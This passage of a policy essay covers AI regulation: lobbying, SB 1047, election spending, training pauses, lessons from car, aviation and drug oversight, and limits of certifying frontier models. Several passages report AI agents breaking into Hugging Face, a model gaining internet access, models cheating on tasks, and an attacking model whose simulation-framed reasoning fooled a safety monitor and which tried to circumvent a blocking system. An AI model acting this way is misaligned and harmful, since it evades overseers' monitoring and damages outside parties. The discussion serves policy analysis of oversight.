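Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is stronger because he explains how money would influence them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn that much from the company's own backers are not independent, he argues, and those who earn a fifth of it for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He thinks evaluators without that backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

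Amodei's November plan would address part of this problem by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model. But the difference in pay would remain, so a government inspector might be just as tempted by a job at Anthropic, unless the law made inspectors wait a few years before joining a company they had inspected.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

Companies' lobbying also shows what they want. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes records of OpenAI's contacts with European officials, which Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which put strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper to officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". GPT-3 was the language model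 that preceded ChatGPT.

OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have treated a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave the makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. By then Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said OpenAI was asking politicians for regulation and boasting about its safety work, but refusing to let that work become the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

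In 2023 Altman wanted licences for models much more capable than the ones on sale, and GPT-3 was nowhere near that level, so he was not flatly contradicting himself. But his company was resisting strict rules for the products it had while he supported them for products it did not yet have, and it is easy to support a rule that won't apply for years.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied almost immediately. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least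 $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent such harms. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one.

The bill also required yearly outside audits and a report within 72 hours of any safety incident. It protected employees who raised concerns, and the state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. No official had to approve a model, however, so SB 1047 was closer to self-certification for cars than to type certification for aircraft. The companies took these positions:

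| Who | Position on the final bill | Would it have applied to their largest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Yes |
| Musk, owner of xAI | California should probably pass it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Against; preferred federal rules | Yes |
| Google and Meta | Against | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm | Against | It trained no models, but had invested in companies that did |
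| Hinton and Bengio | For | They had none |

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill, even though they could afford to comply and their lawyers would have coped better than a startup's. This is the best evidence against the idea that the leading AI companies as a group want strict rules as a barrier to competition.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill also casts doubt on its sincerity, because the bill demanded much less than the licences Altman had requested the year before. OpenAI gave a defensible reason, that one federal policy would be better than a patchwork of state laws. But more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, urged Governor Newsom to sign. Some of them risked annoying an employer whose shares they owned, so their support is harder to attribute to financial self-interest than a chief executive's.

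In July, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. The legislature then dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to seek penalties before a disaster. Anthropic gave the amended bill its cautious approval in August. A critic can say that the company weakened its own regulation, and a defender can say that it was more willing to be regulated than OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Musk's motives are harder to judge. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Nevada's records show he had incorporated it about two weeks before the letter appeared. A pause would have given him time to catch up. In 2024 he supported SB 1047 and repeated his long-held view that governments should regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. The bill would have bound xAI, but it would also have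 burdened OpenAI, which he was suing. Either fear of AI or a wish to catch up would explain his actions in both years.

### Altman's change of mind

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Altman had a chance at a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025 to ask for the federal rules that OpenAI had said it preferred. Two years earlier, a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation to the Senate, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, but now he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In the transcript printed in Lima-Strong (2025), *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, a far milder measure than licensing. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can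 be helpful." The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave, all said yes.

Advances in AI cannot easily explain the change in Altman's position, because in 2023 he wanted licences once models became more capable, and by 2025 they had. He may have become more worried about China, since he told the senators that the American lead was not large. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) notes that a different party was in power. The main guess in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a different mood.

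The mood had changed again by September 2026, when Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In November he asked for limits on superintelligence. The accidents of 2026 were a good reason to change his mind, and he may have been sincere, but a legislator would be unwise to assume that his support for strict rules will survive the next change of government.

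### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money came from donors on different sides, and much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

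Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic and $1 million from Amodei. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went on elections. That condition has limited value, because the gift can free other donors' money for elections.

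The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), describes super PACs like Leading the Future as aiming to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

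Brockman's donations are the hardest conduct to reconcile with the warnings. He co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence, but he had already helped pay for a campaign against the co-author of a fairly modest disclosure law. He could consistently want strict limits from Congress and none from the states, but he would then do better to support candidates who promised strict federal limits than a network that promises light regulation.

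Anthropic's spending matches its public statements, which counts against the charge that it is bluffing. The spending doesn't prove good motives, since a company seeking regulatory capture would also pay to elect people who favour regulation.

### Pauses and delays

A company gives something up when it stops work, so a pause is better evidence of sincere concern than an essay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

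These pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look, because each followed an accident. A company that cared only about profit would also want to fix software that attacked outsiders, especially before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies were reportedly preparing share sales at the time and seemed to be competing to appear more concerned about safety. Amodei would call this competition a race to the top, though a cynic would see it as advertising. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

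Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

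Others doubt that the pause was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. The investment firm Wedbush expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to a headline and summary in EconoTimes.

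ABC News reports that METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks, working at the doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would produce 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed. The delay is a real concession to safety, but it is small compared with the acceleration that made Amodei ask for pacing.

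### When a self-interested argument is sound

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for the odd alliances behind many regulations. Baptists wanted the law to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competition. Andreessen has cast AI executives as the bootleggers. Even if he is right, the danger could be real, because companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do. Whether regulation is a good idea would still depend on its effects, as the case for the Sunday ban depended on what it did to drinking and crime.

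Similarly, Philip Morris, the leading US cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Its main competitors opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would protect the best-known brand. Health campaigners also supported the law, which may have been good policy even if Philip Morris backed it out of self-interest.

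Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim. If Amodei says that a model inside Anthropic is too dangerous to release, a legislator largely has to trust him or send an inspector. The break-in at Hugging Face is different because the victim could confirm it. Hinton and Bengio also share many of the leaders' fears without running a company that sells frontier models. Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Huang sells chips, and Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, so ignoring everyone with money at stake would exclude most of the debate.

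Some future decisions could help show whether concern or self-interest is behind the calls for regulation. Sacks wants the rules limited to true frontier companies. If Anthropic accepted a much higher computing threshold, with smaller models covered only if tests showed them to be dangerous, it would give up most of the barrier he complains about, which a company that wanted the barrier would resist doing. Brockman could stop funding candidates who oppose the limits he asks for. OpenAI could publish the amendments it sends to legislators, so that people could compare them with Altman's speeches without filing a freedom of information request.

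The earliest test comes in January 2027. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Extending it while OpenAI and Google carried on would be expensive, and so hard to explain as advertising. If Anthropic starts on time, its embedded evaluators could say whether it met its original standard or lowered it.

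## What regulation did for cars, aircraft and drugs

Musk, Altman and Amodei have all pointed to industries in which they think regulation worked. Driving in the United States is much safer than it was in 1966, and flying has improved even more since 1959. But roads, engines and hospitals improved over the same years, so a falling death rate doesn't by itself show what the regulators achieved. Some people worry that drug regulators' caution has caused more deaths than it has prevented.

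### How late the rules came

Musk told the governors in 2017 that regulation normally follows a string of disasters and a public outcry. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2017), published the same month, made much the same point about the rules for food, drugs, cars and airlines.

Cars fit this description best. The yearly figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) add up to nearly 1.5 million deaths on American roads by the end of 1965. That year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the design of the Chevrolet Corvair. According to ABC 17 News, Nader also blamed the government for standards so lax that only a perfect driver could avoid an accident. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologize to a Senate subcommittee.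 Congress passed the safety law in 1966.

The first US law requiring proof that drugs were safe followed a poisoning. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, as a liquid. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and tested the flavour but not the toxicity. No law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the stock only because the product was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed it in June 1938.

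The main new requirement in the 1962 law was proof that drugs worked, but the law passed because of a scandal over safety. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children worldwide suffered severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data, as the 1938 law already allowed. The scandal revived the stalled bill, which also tightened the rules on experimental drugs. That change was more relevant to thalidomide, because the company seeking to sell it in America had handed out samples through doctors.

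Aviation is a partial exception. Congress passed the first federal aviation law in 1926, when U.S. airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers a year. Dozens of airmail pilots had died by then, but the industry lobbied for the law because it doubted that the public would fly without one. Later reforms did follow disasters. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later, Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

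Musk was therefore right about cars and mostly right about drugs, but early aviation shows that an industry may want regulation before it has many customers.

### Whether the 1966 law made driving safer

The usual measure of road safety is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. The figures through 2024 come from FHWA, and the latest from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

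| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

At the 1966 rate, Americans driving as far as they did in 2024 would have suffered about 181,000 deaths instead of 39,254. The safety law may not explain all of this difference, because the rate was already falling before 1966. It fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966, and by only 2.7% a year between 1966 and 2025. Someone who saw only these two averages might conclude that the law achieved nothing.

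We cannot tell from the trend alone what would have happened without the law. Much of the earlier improvement came from paved roads, traffic lights and driving tests, which a country can introduce only once. The rate rose by 12% in the five years before the law and fell by 24% in the seven years after it. After that, a fuel shortage and a lower national speed limit made the law's effect harder to isolate.

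In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman used statistics to estimate what the road death rate would have been without regulation, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the compulsory safety devices. Peltzman argued that people drive less carefully when they feel better protected. If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but belted drivers crash twice as often, just as many drivers die and more pedestrians get hurt. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* summarizes his finding as some drivers' lives saved, offset by more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

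In a longer version, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) treated the extra risk-taking as a sign that the devices did make accidents less harmful. On this view, the engineers were right that seat belts protect people in a crash, but wrong to expect that drivers would behave as before.

Economists have argued ever since about how large this offsetting effect is:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of it, but the engineering benefits appeared to swamp it.
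- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or none.
- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought it large enough to leave only modest savings, though their estimate was imprecise.
- Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that laws making people wear seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving, but saved fewer than the government had claimed.

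Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) pointed out that most of the tests supporting Peltzman used population totals, which are weak evidence of how individual drivers respond. They followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. So drivers may offset much of the benefit of some devices by taking more risks, but little of the benefit of others. Peltzman has since called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, but he stands by the theory. Drivers probably offset part of the safety gain, but rarely all of it.

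The official estimate is much more favorable. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That figure deserves some suspicion because the agency is evaluating its own work, and the detailed accounts are more modest than the announcement. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute 37% of the benefits to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. Even that share is uncertain, since carmakers may voluntarily fit equipment that they expect the government to require.

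The remaining benefits, which the study attributes to the standards themselves, come to $10.9 trillion, against costs of $586 billion. If bolder driving cancelled half of these benefits, the rest would still be about nine times the costs. Most of the $10.9 trillion is the value the study places on life and health rather than money saved, but the benefits would still exceed the costs if that value were set much lower.

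But regulating the product was not enough. The US government required seat belts in new cars by 1968, but no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984, when only about one American in seven wore one. Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, calculated that American road deaths fell by 16% over 23 years, while those in Britain, Canada and Australia fell by 46% to 51%. Cars were improving in all four countries. This comparison supports Ng's and Huang's view that rules about use matter, though it does not show that safer cars were unnecessary.

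### Why flying became safer

Airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969 (Werfelman, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate fell by a further 60% between the last two decades. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also includes propeller aircraft and counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

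These figures come from a manufacturer and a trade association, which both benefit when flying looks safe. Boeing's latest edition leaves out the 2025 Air India crash, which killed 241 people on board, because its cause was still officially classified as "undetermined". But no plausible correction to the figures would eliminate a fall this large.

It is harder to say how much of the fall regulators caused. The FAA began work at the end of 1958, just as American airlines were introducing jets, so there is no earlier period of unregulated jet travel to compare with. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits much of the fall to the technology in each new generation of aircraft. Safety also depends on more than approving a design. IATA's figures show that African airlines had about 50 times as many accidents per flight as those in North Asia in 2021–2025, although both buy aircraft from the same few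 manufacturers. Training, maintenance, runways and local inspectors must account for much of that gap.

The evidence for accident investigation is better, because particular remedies can be traced to particular crashes. After two British Comet jets broke up in 1954, investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until metal fatigue split it open. Manufacturers everywhere learned to test for this weakness, which the Comet's designers had badly underestimated.

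Investigators also learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing 92 people, after its pilots and the controllers understood an instruction differently. A United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same place after the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The FAA then required equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and in 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from the whole industry.

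This system is less complete than its reputation suggests. IATA found that countries completed only 63% of the reports that an international treaty required for accidents from 2019 to 2023. The regions that complete the most reports also don't necessarily have the fewest accidents. The former Soviet countries completed 81% of theirs, compared with 67% in North Asia, but had about 12 times North Asia's accident rate. A report written in one country can still help airlines everywhere, but only if someone acts on it.

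### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the worst recent failure of type certification, the process Amodei wants to imitate. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual.

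The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributes to regulatory capture. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the investigators as saying that FAA managers had undercut their own experts and sided with Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and an expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had judged the delegation system basically sound in January 2020. Congress still tightened the system that December, and the FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf.

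Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House transportation committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI in the same way, because a certificate shows only that a product passed the tests somebody thought of.

Strict certification may also have encouraged the MAX's design. The plane was the twelfth variation on an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967. A manufacturer that modifies an old type can avoid some of the newest requirements, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training. An AI company facing a long review for each new model would have a similar reason to call its next model an update.

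The failure to learn was just as bad. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the remedy in the maintenance log, and the next crew faced the fault without it. After the crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

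### What drug approval costs

Two years before the seat belt study, Peltzman had become known for criticizing the 1962 drug law. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He concluded that the loss from delayed drugs exceeded the law's benefit "by orders of magnitude", in the words of Chicago Booth.

The number of new drugs certainly fell, but the law did not cause all of the fall. New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, perhaps because chemists had made the easiest discoveries. Britain is a useful comparison because it had no similar effectiveness rule at the time. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have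 fallen as much as Britain's anyway, American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

Some of the drugs that the 1962 law kept off the market would not have helped patients. The law also made the FDA check whether products it had approved since 1938 on safety alone worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Patients had been paying for these products, and some had presumably taken them instead of a treatment that worked.

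The AIDS epidemic drew attention to the harm that slow drug approval could do. Dying patients had little to fear from side effects. Activists occupied the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and by the end of the decade, according to Chicago Booth, the agency was letting AIDS patients have some drugs after only the first phase of human trials.

The best evidence on speed comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe. The agency became faster mainly because it had more staff, and it kept its requirement for evidence. An AI regulator with too few staff could cause long delays, whatever its standards.

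### Strict rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

This record helps explain why Amodei, in his June 2026 essay, asks for aviation-style rules for AI and faster approval of medicines. He argues that AI's dangers appear quickly and that nobody has experience handling them. Drug regulators, he says, have plenty of experience, but they designed their procedures for a slower pace and assumed that most new drugs would fail. He expects AI to produce far more drugs, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and fears that the present system would become backlogged.

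These reasons are consistent with each other, and the evidence on drug delay supports him. Regulators' pessimism is also grounded in fact, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI raised the success rate, it would be reasonable to ask for less testing.

The reasons are harder to reconcile when AI designed the drug. Amodei wants caution about AI because it is new and hard to predict, but so is a medicine that works in an entirely new way. With the AI simulations he wants regulators to accept, the model that designed a drug and the model that checked it might have learned from the same flawed data, and both could miss the same danger. Amodei rightly says that regulators should adopt such methods only once they work, but regulators can find that out only by comparing the simulations with trials on real patients.

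He also suggests developing more surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a blood test result that stand in for what patients care about. This has gone badly wrong before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Surrogates later worked well for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood proved a good guide to survival. In both cases, regulators learned whether to trust the surrogate from trials that recorded deaths.

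Amodei's position would be most consistent if he favored relaxing the rules for drugs step by step, as results came in, while keeping outside checks on the AI that designs the drugs. His essay is compatible with this, though his warning against "excessive skepticism" is somewhat at odds with it.

### Accidents that leave survivors

Car, aircraft and drug regulators all made serious mistakes, but in each case people survived to correct them. Regulators also had plenty of evidence to learn from. Of the 306 jet accidents that Boeing counts between 2016 and 2025, 275 killed nobody. Statisticians can study tens of thousands of road deaths a year, and drug trials are designed to detect harm while few people are exposed to it.

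Very low risks need an enormous amount of experience to confirm. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, it is possible to be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it was as safe as today's average of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, a new type of aircraft would need this many flights without one:

3 × 5.6 million ≈ 17 million

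No manufacturer can make 17 million test flights before selling an aircraft, so even in aviation, certification is an informed prediction, which the aircraft's record in service later confirms or refutes.

The same method could work for AI accidents that are common and limited, such as agents breaking into outside systems. Judging by aviation, companies would have to share their near misses with competitors, which United did not do, and a regulator would have to act after the first accident rather than the second. The method would help much less with extinction, because decades of surviving older systems would be little evidence that a new and far more capable one was safe. Regulators would have to get it right the first time, which regulators of cars, aircraft and drugs have often failed to do.

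## Whether an AI model can be tested as an aircraft or a drug

The FAA and the FDA can predict with some confidence how an approved product will perform in use, because aircraft and drugs mostly meet five conditions that frontier models meet much less well.

| Condition | An airliner | A drug | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | Carrying passengers within set limits of weight, speed and height | Treating a named illness at a stated dose | Almost anything a user can describe |
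| Known ways of failing | Fatigue, fire, engine failure and others, learned from a century of crashes | Organ damage, bad interactions and others, though surprises occur | Some, such as cheating on tasks; new models bring new ones |
| An agreed standard | The certification basis, settled before testing | Substantial evidence of benefit, and acceptable risks | Thresholds that each company sets for itself |
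| Tests that predict behaviour in service | Mostly | Partly, since trials miss rare effects | Doubtful |
| A product that stays the same | Changes to the design need approval | Changes to the formula need approval | The weights can stay fixed, but the tools, instructions and safeguards around them change |

The difficulty is in testing general-purpose models, not all AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models before release, notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A program that looks for tumours in breast scans does one task, and a hospital can compare its answers with biopsy results. Nobody can draw up a similar comparison for a model that writes contracts, runs laboratory equipment and comforts the bereaved.

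The lack of an agreed standard is already causing problems. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that might dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR reached this conclusion after seeing a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. The FAA would not know how to act on a similar finding that a wing had plausibly failed its load test. Amodei wants tests that can block a release, which will require a clearer threshold.

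The model that outsiders test may differ from the one customers use. Every copy of a model is identical, but a company can keep training the model after outsiders have examined it. METR (2026) published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, based on observations from 23 September of a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Customers then connect a model to their own software and give it instructions that no tester saw. An airline that changed a certified aircraft in an equivalent way would need new approval.

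### What a clean test record proves

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for flights applies to AI tests too, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose a model has an unknown probability *p* of doing something disastrous on any one task. The probability that it completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper limit on *p* by asking how large it could be before such a clean record became less than 5% likely:

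(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

An evaluator who puts Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, through 3,000 tasks without a disaster can therefore be 95% confident that it causes fewer than one disaster per 1,000 tasks. But if customers give Heron ten million tasks a day, that rate would still allow almost 10,000 disasters a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million test tasks without a disaster.

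Software makers, unlike aircraft makers, can run tests on that scale. When Anthropic searched for accidents in the summer of 2026, it scanned about 481 million records of its models at work. It is harder to make the tests independent and similar to real use. Thirty million runs of the same few hundred exercises would show how Heron performs on those exercises, but very little about the rest of its work.

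Aviation has a much stricter target. Under FAA guidance, any failure capable of destroying an airliner should be "extremely improbable", or have about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from past accident rates. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 such potential failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

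By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion clean flight hours to demonstrate this for a single failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. So engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, can fly on any one of them, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is:

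1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

About 3,000 hours of testing per system without a failure would support that figure, provided the systems fail independently. If 1% of failures had a cause that disabled all three systems, the chance of losing all three would be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the target. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. More than 110 people died. The calculation also depends on engineers recognizing which failures are catastrophic, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX.

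For AI, the nearest equivalent to spare hydraulics would be the redundant safeguards that the former OpenAI employee David Robinson wants laboratories to adopt. A regulator could multiply their failure rates in the same way only if the safeguards failed independently, and Anthropic's work on its own accidents suggests that they would not. The company gave the record of one attack to a monitor, itself an AI model, that reviews what other models have done. The attacker's faulty written reasoning, which described everything as a simulation, also misled the monitor into flagging only about 1% of the attacker's actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

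Newer monitors, which Anthropic designed to halt an escape in progress, reliably caught the same behaviour. Several safeguards are therefore better than one, but nobody can yet reliably measure how well they work together. A model may also try one barrier after another. When Anthropic replayed the attack with a blocking system in place, the model often tried to get around it, though only in fairly simple ways. Engineers also cannot remove the part of a neural network that makes it follow an instruction and test it separately, as they would a pump.

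### Best performance and consistent performance

Certification depends on how rarely a model fails at ordinary tasks, but AI companies usually report how often it succeeds at hard ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

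The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Inconsistency still matters for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time completes four steps without a mistake 89% of the time, and 100 steps only 5% of the time.

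A regulator would need both measures, for different dangers. If a model gives correct instructions for a biological weapon once in four attempts, a terrorist can ask four times, so its best performance matters. A safeguard that is supposed to refuse the request must do so consistently.

Repeating a test can also change its result. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats. Overall scores were very stable, because averaging over many tests removes most of the noise. This stability helps in ranking models, but a law that blocked a release over one failed test would sometimes block it by chance.

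### Models that recognize a test

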